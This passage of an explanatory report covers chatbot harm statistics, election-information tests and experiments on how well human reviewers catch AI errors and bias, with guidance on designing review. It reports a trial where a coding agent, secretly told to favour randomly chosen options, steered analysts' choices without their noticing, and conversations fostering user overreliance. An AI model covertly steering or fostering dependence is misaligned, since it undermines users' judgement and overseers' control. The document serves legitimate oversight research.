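To find out whether the problem was growing, Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps these longer than others. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Personal subjects became more common, but that explains only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, though the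 increase took several months.

The worrying share could also have risen because users rated fewer conversations of other kinds. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 are complaints about plain failures, such as code that doesn't run. If a better model eliminates 200 of those complaints, the worrying share rises from 3% to 3.75% with no change in the number of worrying conversations. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and also suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose their troubles. They don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

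The ratings on those conversations are also relevant to the GPT-4o case. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three harms, and to those in which they had actually adopted a distorted belief. Approval was well below average only where the signs of harm often included the user's regret. Thumbs-down ratings can therefore help detect harm that users recognise, but users mostly don't recognise overreliance as harm.

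### Politics, voting and an outside test

Anthropic also publishes figures on political use. In a one-week sample of 250,000 conversations, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01% (at most about 25 conversations) asked whom or what to vote for, and 0.002% (at most about 5) broke Anthropic's election rules. By Election Day in November, the share about elections or voting had risen to more than 5%, according to the company's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). People asked for help in deciding how to vote much more often in obscure contests, such as judicial races, where they presumably had less information to check the answer against.

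These figures count what people ask about. They don't measure bias, which would require grading the answers. A company could sample real questions about one party's candidates, ask the model again with the other party's candidates substituted, and compare the replies. For its election tests, Anthropic instead wrote more than 600 prompts and reported that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. Searching can give a model current information, but its answer can still be wrong.

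*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on an outside test of seven AI products, conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. On 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced the addition of voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. The ChatGPT figure may partly predate this change.

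The test also found that 32% of replies to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company that tested only in English could easily miss this kind of bias.

A second outside test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), found a similar amount of error when it evaluated the accuracy and sourcing of chatbots' answers to election questions. ISD judged 12% of the answers to general questions in English inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% accurate but incomplete. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. ISD counted the whole 12% as potentially misleading, whereas the nonprofit counted fewer than half of its 13.9% because it required a specific consequence for the voter. Outside graders also choose their own measures, and here the choice roughly doubles the share of answers counted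 as potentially misleading.

### Who chooses the measures

Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that policymakers and the public need monitoring to understand how AI affects politics and to have a say in it. Company figures alone can't provide that. OpenAI, for example, decided what counts as emotional reliance, what counts as a good reply to it, which model to compare with and when to publish. Such choices can be a problem even when the company is honest. In April 2025 OpenAI misled itself about an update with its own measures, even though it had good reason to want to know that the update was bad.

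Only the companies have the conversations, and this matters most for rare harms. No outsider with a list of test questions would have found the users who sent Claude's messages and regretted it. The voting test can show how often an answer is wrong, but not how many people asked. If a chatbot has a million US conversations on Election Day, 5% of them are about elections or voting, and a tenth of those are about how to vote, that makes 5,000 conversations about how to vote. An error rate of one in three would put wrong or outdated information into about 1,700 of them. The company knows how many conversations there are and what share are about each topic, and outsiders have estimated the error rate.

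Privacy is a reason to keep the conversations secret, but not to keep the measurement method secret. Anthropic has published the instructions its models used to rate the 1.5 million conversations, and another company could run them on its own traffic. Until one does, readers can't tell from OpenAI's 0.15% of users and Anthropic's 0.076% of conversations which chatbot carries the greater risk. Outsiders could also check a company's detection system with seeded errors, by holding a few hundred scripted conversations through ordinary accounts, some with clear signs of dependence and some without. They could then ask the company how many of each kind its system had flagged, which it could answer without revealing any real user's conversations.

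## How often human reviewers catch AI errors and bias

To test human reviewers, researchers use AI outputs that they know are wrong, or advice that they know favours one group, and measure how much of it the reviewers miss. A company could test its detection system in much the same way with scripted conversations, because the tester knows which ones the system should flag.

### Two standards of success

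In the grants office's bad month, the officials and the model together made 105 errors. The model alone would have made 100, and the officials alone would have made 130. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) offer two possible standards for success. The first is that people and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than people working without the AI. The grants office fails the first standard but meets the second.

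An office should compare its reviewers' results with those of the AI alone to judge whether the reviewers are worth employing, and with those of officials working without the AI to judge whether the AI is worth using. The second comparison gets harder over time, because once everyone uses the model, there are no new unaided decisions to compare with.

Schemmer and colleagues' test of appropriate reliance is demanding because it requires people working with an AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In most experiments that make both comparisons, the combination falls short on at least one.

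### Doctors with a failing AI

Schlicker and colleagues gave 48 participants an AI that became less accurate during the study. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and only 11 were experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the AI for each one. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate when its makers validated it, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had broken.

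While the AI was 90% accurate, the participants scored 81%, so they would have scored higher by accepting every recommendation. After that period, they did better than the AI but worse than people who judged the recordings without it. When the AI was wrong every time, they scored 58%. Each answer was either "normal" or "abnormal", so they accepted 42% of the wrong recommendations (95% interval about 34% to 49%). A participant who realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite of each recommendation.

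In every block, the participants met one standard and failed the other. They did worse than the AI alone when it was good, and worse than they would have done without it when it was bad.

Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline afterwards. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable. Participants had rejected many wrong recommendations one at a time without concluding that the AI was failing. A grants official could similarly correct each misread bank statement without ever reporting a fault.

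Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before relying on the AI. It didn't help. In the final block this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, so it is poor evidence that answering first does harm. But the participants who answered first were often right initially, and many gave up their right answers. Their unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, yet they lost confidence in them, and did so before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

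The experiment has several limits. A quick fall to 0% accuracy is unusual, and each block had only ten recordings. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. Participants also couldn't examine the patients and had little information about them beyond age group and sex.

Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of when human review improves accuracy overall. Human involvement lowered accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points when the AI worked well and raised it by about 58 when the AI failed completely. If those were the only two conditions, the AI would have to fail completely more than about 13% of the time, or roughly one month in eight, for review to raise average accuracy. Monitoring would catch such a failure much sooner. The grants office's running score, which doubles with every wrong recommendation in the sample, would pass 100 after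 seven checked files.

### Why wrong outputs get through

A reviewer may accept an error because it came from a machine, or because they don't know enough to recognise it. These causes call for different responses, and the heart-sound experiment can't fully separate them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that a lack of knowledge matters.

They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks. Each person saw ten tables from company reports with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions, "according to the AI", and had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same material. They scored only the last seven tables, of which four had wrong suggestions. How many errors people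 caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| What was wrong with the suggestion | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A garbled number, such as a wrong digit | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

Every screen showed the definitions at the bottom. In another table the suggestion was right, but people needed some knowledge of how companies account for electricity to see why, and only 21% accepted it. Deference to the machine can't explain that result, because people who deferred would have accepted the suggestion. The misread insurance payout in the grants office resembles the last row of the table. The £1,800 appears in the bank statement, but an official will catch the mistake only if they know that a single payout doesn't count as monthly income.

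People reviewing the AI's suggestions got about 67% of the seven tables right, while the suggestions alone were right on three of seven, or 43%. Reviewers therefore did much better than the AI alone, though an AI that was wrong more than half the time was easy to improve on. Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether people did better with them than they would have on their own.

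The high error rate also affects what looks like the study's most useful finding, that people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it. The sceptics did better because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more right ones. When four suggestions in seven are wrong, rejecting everything scores 57% and accepting everything scores 43%, so a general tendency to object improves accuracy. In the grants office, where 95% of recommendations are right, the same tendency could easily cause more errors than it prevented. The attitude figures also cover fewer than half of the participants, because only 1,230 completed the survey.

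The effect of requiring reviewers to correct errors also depends on which mistakes are counted. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, which the researchers present as a warning about added effort. But these participants also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. The paper's fuller statistical model showed no difference in accuracy.

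Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong had no clear effect on how people treated the other seven. People spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, which suggests that time stamps are a poor way to identify careful reviewers.

To isolate deference to AI, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only where people think it came from. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. The teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. The experiment randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Silicon Canals describes an example in which the work deserves an eight but is marked five, although four of the five parts of the answer have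 ticks and the screen shows everything a teacher needs to correct the mark.

Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between the teacher's revised mark and a fair one. When the original mark was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger if the mark was labelled as AI-generated, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. The 22% describes how far teachers' corrections fell short, not how often they caught errors. For example, if a fair mark was eight and teachers raised a colleague's five to seven on average, they would raise the AI's five to just under 6.8. This is a small loss for one pupil, but across a school system it would affect everyone whom the software marked too harshly.

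The label made no statistically significant difference for marks that were too lenient. This doesn't show that people trust a machine more when it is strict, because an effect can be significant for harsh marks and not for lenient ones without the two effects being reliably different. If people do trust a strict machine more, that would be a problem for the grants office, where an overly harsh error means wrongly refusing an application.

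The teachers were also assessing an invented case, with no pupil who might complain. The experiment still shows that the word "AI" can make professionals less thorough in correcting a mistake, even when they have all the information they need to spot it.

### Judgment calls with no right answer

Many expert decisions have more than one defensible answer, so a reviewer has no error to catch. Researchers can still measure whose preference prevails. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin randomised the AI's advice, as the grants office did with the files that had divided its panel.

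Fifty data analysts spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate whether an advice service had made an invented cooperative's farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending the service. *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes four choices they faced. They had to decide whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to compare farms before and after they joined or compare members with non-members after statistical adjustment. They also had to decide whether the estimate should cover all the farms or only those that had joined, and whether large farms should count for more.

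For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

They went with the agent's preference on 86% of the four choices, when chance would give 50%. The trial estimated four effects, the first and last of which measure deference as the grants office did:

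| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical choices | 72 percentage points | below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a position the analyst had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Recommending something at odds with the analyst's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
| The final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, and chance could plausibly explain it. This does not show that the analysts kept control of the most important decision, because the earlier choices had largely settled it by then. Each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the cooperative's board wanted to expand the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The agent's preferences on the four choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service,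 compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the planned ones, and it leaves out analysts who recommended a compromise.

Forming an opinion first gave analysts limited protection against the agent's influence. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that analysts who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. This figure rests on fewer cases than the 86%, because the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position in 77% of the choices. Many of the analysts probably had no view for the agent to change.

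When asked to justify their choices, 77% of analysts repeated one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If the grants office asked officials to write a paragraph explaining each decision, as evidence that they had thought about it, some of those paragraphs could well give the model's reasoning rather than the official's.

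On a single project, it may not matter which option the assistant picks, since both are defensible. It matters more when thousands of people use the same assistant. KIberblick notes that when the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten departments that each asked it for help would then tend to reach the same conclusion, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

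The agent in this trial was instructed to take a side and seldom explained why a competent person might choose differently, so an ordinary agent might have less influence. The trial also used a single task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The main effect was 72 points, so the late registration is unlikely to have changed that finding, but it is a reason for more caution about the borderline results.

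The agent also seems to have been useful. Another 11 analysts chose to do the task without it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. That is about six analyses out of 11 compared with three out of 50, a gap too wide to be due to chance. But the analysts who chose to work without the agent may have differed from the others in skill or in how seriously they took the task. If even half of the gap is due to the agent, an office that banned it to protect its staff's independence would get more analyses with flawed methods or code.

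### Whether reviewers filter out biased advice

Biased advice is also hard to catch, because each biased recommendation can look reasonable on its own. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 1,411 hiring and lending professionals from Italy and Germany followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

A little arithmetic shows what this means for the final decisions. If officials follow the model in a fixed share of cases, f, whatever it recommends, and otherwise decide for themselves, then

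final gap = f × model's gap + (1 − f) × officials' own gap

where each gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates. Suppose the model's gap is 10 percentage points, the officials' own gap is 5, and they follow the model 80% of the time. The final gap is 9 points. An audit would find that bias had shrunk after human review, although no official had noticed any. Replacing the model with a fair one would reduce the gap to 1 point, which is the officials' own contribution. This fits what the Joint Research Centre found: decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, but participants' personal biases still affected them.

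Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people follow a biased AI's recommendations. Online, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations of varying status. The candidates were equally qualified men of different races, and the recommendations came from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled. Without AI, or with a neutral one, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured either group, people chose that group's candidates in up to 90% of cases. When the AI was severely biased, people's choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

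The two standards apply to bias as well as to errors. These participants did marginally better than the AI alone and much worse than they would have done without it. They had shown no overall preference when working alone, so they weren't unusually prejudiced. They also couldn't tell from one shortlist that the AI had a preference, because a run of recommendations for qualified white candidates looks suspicious only to someone who counts how often it happens. A recruiter who screens hundreds of people a month might begin to notice, though the misread files of self-employed applicants show how easily a pattern can go unnoticed among ten officials.

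Real recruiters' decisions look somewhat better. In Kaya and Bogers' study of Jobindex, recruiters who took candidates from the AI's list chose a group with a smaller gender gap than the list itself, almost as small as the gap among candidates chosen without the list. There are two reasons for caution. Recruiters were free to choose when to use the list, and the arithmetic above shows that the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if they had paid no attention to gender and merely ignored the AI some of the time.

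### Evidence that people improve on the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known summary of the older evidence, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This suggests that in most of these experiments, the AI improved people's performance more than they improved the AI's.

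The average includes both gains and losses. The combination tended to beat both the person and the AI when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to lower the results when the AI was better. Losses were also concentrated in tasks that involve choosing between options, as the grants office does, while tasks that involve creating something showed gains.

AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since those experiments were done. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, the first standard should now be harder to meet. The same would happen in the grants office if the model improved and the officials' habits stayed the same.

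The most encouraging evidence comes from a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

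This is nearly the opposite of what happened with the heart sounds, probably because the Allegheny staff had information that the tool lacked. The tool calculated its score from administrative records, while the staff had also heard what the caller was reporting, so a low score for a family with an alarming call would look odd to them. The doctors had only the recording that the AI had already judged, and the people reviewing emissions figures had only the table. An official who has spoken to the woman with the insurance payout is somewhat like the Allegheny staff, while an official who has only the file and the model's summary is closer to the doctors.

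The evidence from Allegheny County is limited. Staff there were less likely to follow a wrong score, but they may still have followed many of them. The tool also gave them only a number, whereas a language model provides a paragraph of reasons, and the analysts who worked with Claude Code ended up repeating such reasons as their own. It would be useful to know whether the Allegheny staff would have resisted the faulty scores as well if each had come with a fluent explanation.

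### Whether laboratory results apply to real work

Several of these experiments used people with relevant expertise, which weakens the objection that participants weren't experts, but not the objection that they had nothing at stake. The participants in Greece were working teachers, those in the Joint Research Centre's experiment worked in hiring and lending, and those in Anthropic's trial had to pass a test on the statistical methods they would use. In that trial, neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网. Schlicker and colleagues also found that experience made no difference to their results, but neither study was large enough to rule out a moderate benefit. Almost half of the participants in the heart-sound study had no professional experience, so comparisons with the 11 experienced doctors are weak evidence.

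Expertise in the method may also be a poor substitute for knowing the case. The analysts were new to farming. Someone who had run the cooperative for 20 years would probably have had firm views on whether yield per hectare was the right measure.

The only direct test of incentives is a weak one. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus for accuracy, and it made no meaningful difference. But the bonus was 75 pence and only the most accurate 10% would receive it, so it was worth about 7.5 pence to the average participant. The researchers accept that it may have been too small. They also suggest that participants were already doing their best at a hard task, in which case a bonus would not help them catch more errors. The 31% catch rate for errors of definition fits this explanation.

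A doctor who might harm a patient has much more at stake than 75 pence, and that probably affects how they review AI output. It is less clear that higher stakes make the review better, because the incentives at work don't all favour accuracy, as the Robodebt targets showed.

The high error rates in these experiments probably make reviewers look better than they are. Half of the 40 recommendations in the heart-sound study were wrong, as were four of the seven scored suggestions in Beck and colleagues' study and all of the marks in the Greek one. Errors in deployed systems are usually much rarer, and people find rare faults hard to watch for. In the last block of the heart-sound study, doctors accepted 42% of the wrong recommendations after the AI had been wrong on nine of the previous 20. By contrast, an official in the grants office who reaches a misread bank statement has typically just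 read 19 correct recommendations.

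## Designing human review that changes outcomes

An official who reads every file in the grants office encounters one wrong recommendation in twenty. If the office sent officials only the files where the model was most likely to be wrong, they would encounter errors more often and have more time to look for them in each file. The office also has to decide what officials see, how much time they have for each file, what they may do about a doubtful recommendation, and who checks their work.

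### Which cases a person sees

Suppose a national agency uses the same model for 2,000 applications a day, and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. If four reviewers work six hours each and check every application, they have 43 seconds for each one. If they catch a quarter of the errors at that pace, they catch 25. Now suppose software scores every recommendation for its risk of error and sends the reviewers only the riskiest fifth. They then have 3.6 minutes for each of 400 applications. If those applications include 70 of the 100 errors and the reviewers catch 60% of them, they catch 42.

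Reviewers also reject some right recommendations by mistake. If they do so 5% of the time, like the grants officials, the results are:

| | Errors caught | Right recommendations rejected | Errors in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Everything, in haste | 25 | 95 | 170 |
| Riskiest fifth, good risk score | 42 | 17 | 75 |
| Riskiest fifth, useless risk score | 12 | 19 | 107 |

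Hasty review is worse than no review in this example, because the reviewers wrongly reject 95 (5%) of the 1,900 correct recommendations. Hurried reviewers might reject fewer recommendations, but the review would help only if they rejected less than 1.3% of the correct ones.

In the last row, the risk score is no better than chance, so the riskiest fifth holds only a fifth of the errors and the agency would do slightly better with no review. That fifth has to hold at least 31 of the 100 errors for review to reduce the total, and at least 42 for reviewers to catch as many errors as they would in haste. A score based on the model's own confidence could even be worse than chance, since the model may assign high confidence to errors such as mistaking an insurance payout for income, which would leave them among the 1,600 files that nobody opens.

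The agency can check the score by having a panel decide 200 files drawn at random from those 1,600. The panel can expect to find about four wrong recommendations if the score is as good as the agency hoped, and about ten if it is useless. The EDPS advises sampling across different groups of people and increasing scrutiny where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A score that works well overall can still miss most errors affecting one group, such as self-employed applicants.

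A more radical option is to let the AI decide some cases alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history improved it slightly. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' performance when the AI predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, but worsened it when the prediction was uncertain.

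Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own, using log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a disease is present):

log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.87 × log-odds before + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

Full weight would be 1 in both places, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If both readings rest on the same ambiguous shadow, the AI's prediction adds little, but a radiologist who treats it as independent counts the shadow twice. This explains how more information could make the radiologists less accurate.

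The researchers then calculated the best division of the work. In most cases, either the AI or a radiologist who had not seen its prediction should decide. The most accurate division reduced the cost of mistakes and saved about half the cost of the radiologists' time, compared with having unaided radiologists read everything. The calculation treats each finding separately and assumes, perhaps wrongly, that radiologists would behave the same way if they knew the AI had kept the easy cases.

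If the grants office were in the EU, it could not copy this division exactly. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* notes that EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, as refusing a grant probably does. The office could let the model approve the clearest cases and have a person assess every proposed refusal, since wrongful refusals do more harm.

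### What the reviewer sees, and when

If an uncertain prediction can make a radiologist less accurate, it may be better to show the prediction later or only on request. This is the idea behind cognitive forcing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several versions. Reviewers can record their own answer first, choose whether to see the AI's answer, or respond to a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?"

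*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with explaining the AI's advice. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an office that chooses software by staff satisfaction may well choose a less effective design. But in more recent work, answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds, and Anthropic's data analysts often gave up positions they had already taken.

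Experiments on incentives also provide some evidence about showing advice only on request. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI got wrong, so following its advice was nearly always a mistake. Without payment for accuracy, people got 11% of questions right when they had to request the advice and 7% when it appeared automatically, compared with 28% for people who had no AI. Having to ask made little difference because people requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions. The request and automatic conditions were in separate experiments with different participants, so the comparison between them is approximate.

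Explaining the advice is the more common remedy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI was right in 80% of cases. This is how often each group answered wrongly:

| | Tutors | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, advice hidden | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, advice shown | 21% | 13% |
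| AI wrong, advice hidden | 52% | 54% |
| AI wrong, advice shown | 66% | 76% |

The tutors overrode correct advice more often than the lay people did, and followed wrong advice less often. Because the AI was usually right, this scepticism lost them more correct answers than it gained. With the AI's verdict, the tutors scored 70% overall and the lay people 74%, while the AI alone scored 80%. At these override rates, the tutors would have done better than the lay people only if the AI had been right less than 57% of the time.

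The tutors may have had little relevant expertise, since they were 22 years old on average and, without the AI, did no better than the lay people. Their performance therefore doesn't show that experts make bad reviewers. An expert who can tell good advice from bad could benefit from the same scepticism.

When the AI gave written reasons, people followed it more often whether it was right or wrong. They took nearly twice as long over each case, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. The EDPS cites a similar danger from a 2021 study, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. For the grants office, showing the line of the bank statement that the model relied on is probably safer than a persuasive paragraph, because the official can check the line.

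An explanation could also warn reviewers that the AI is biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 lay people who decided whether to grant parole in cases adapted from real criminal records. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Participants' gaps in accuracy between African-American and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with only the recommendation, and 11 with the chart as well.

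The number of decisions could explain this result. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Even someone who treats both groups identically will be right more often about one of them by luck, and luck matters more with four cases per group than with sixteen. Participants were right about 60% of the time, and an unbiased person with that accuracy would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter significantly. But chance alone produces a decline very close to the one they reported, so the experiment is poor evidence that the charts reduced bias.

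The charts also came from a random-number generator, so they could not have helped anyone spot a bad recommendation. With the charts, people agreed with the AI about as often as they did without them, and rated the system harder to use. A better test would give everyone the same number of cases in each condition and use a model with a real bias.

### How much time a case gets

The EDPS points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Someone can confirm almost at once that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. Similarly, an official can find £1,800 on a bank statement in seconds, but may have to read three months of statements to establish that it was a single payment.

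But spending more time on each case means reviewing fewer cases. If the agency's four reviewers spent 20 minutes on each file, as the grants officials do, they could review only 72 files a day. If those files held 30% of the errors and the reviewers caught 90% of those, they would catch 27 errors, compared with 42 when they spent 3.6 minutes on each of 400 files. The agency could try several workloads and use seeded errors to measure the catch rate at each.

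The agency should also decide in advance how to handle busy days. If applications rise by half and reviewers still have to read the riskiest fifth, their time per file falls from 3.6 minutes to 2.4 without anyone deciding that this is acceptable. If the agency instead sets a minimum time per file, it has to choose openly between hiring more reviewers, delaying decisions and leaving more files unread.

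Extra time helps only if reviewers spend it checking. In Chen and colleagues' study, people who read the AI's written reasons took longer but were no more accurate. An office that allows four minutes per file should probably also specify what reviewers should check, such as whether the stated income matches the bank statement.

### What the reviewer may do

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Its own examples, most of which appeared earlier, show what happens when one is missing:

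| Condition | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A means of intervening and overriding the system | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override the flight software |
| The information needed to understand and evaluate a decision | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores for the risk of partner violence |
| Agency, meaning real power to override | Some Polish job advisers' managers discouraged or prohibited changes |
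| Fitting intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets for the number of debt notices |

These conditions are necessary for good review but do not guarantee it. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment were free to reject the AI's answer, could hear the recording and had no target to meet, but they still accepted many wrong recommendations.

A reviewer's agency depends on the consequences of using it. If officials get into trouble for mistaken overrides but not for accepting mistaken recommendations, accepting is safer for them. The EDPS also warns against blaming the reviewer for failures of the whole system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person blamed in this way a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

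Reviewers also need a third option besides accepting and rejecting, such as passing a doubtful file to a colleague, but having the option may not be enough. In the first two film-question experiments, participants could say "I don't know". People without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask an AI that always gave an answer declined only 6% and 3%.

Marcoccia and colleagues then tested whether money would help. They paid people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left their pay unchanged if they declined. In the experiment that reminded people of the stakes before every question, the results were:

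| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI on request, unpaid | AI on request, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |

People who could earn or lose money asked for the AI's advice less often. The payments closed about a third of the gap in accuracy between people with and without AI, but they left people with AI far less willing to decline.

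The likely reason is that the AI made people too confident. With these payments, answering is worthwhile for anyone who is more than 50% sure. In the experiment that measured confidence, when money was at stake, people with AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100, compared with 38 for people without AI. Someone who is 74% sure should answer. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to be careful, but doesn't help them see that the AI is wrong.

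This AI was wrong almost every time, so the harm was much greater than a good system would cause. The grants office would also struggle to pay bonuses for accuracy, because it knows the right answer for only a few of each official's files, so the bonuses would mostly reward luck. The office can more easily remove targets that reward speed, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

Training could address the overconfidence more directly. The EDPS advises organisations to show reviewers examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which seeing failures during training reduced automation bias. The grants office could show new officials 20 real errors that its panel found, starting with the insurance payout. It should also tell them which mistakes matter most. Officials who know that a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval can check refusals more carefully.

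### Who reviews the reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and describes two versions. In one, the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's decision and confirms or challenges it. In the other, both decide without seeing each other's opinions, so the first can't influence the second.

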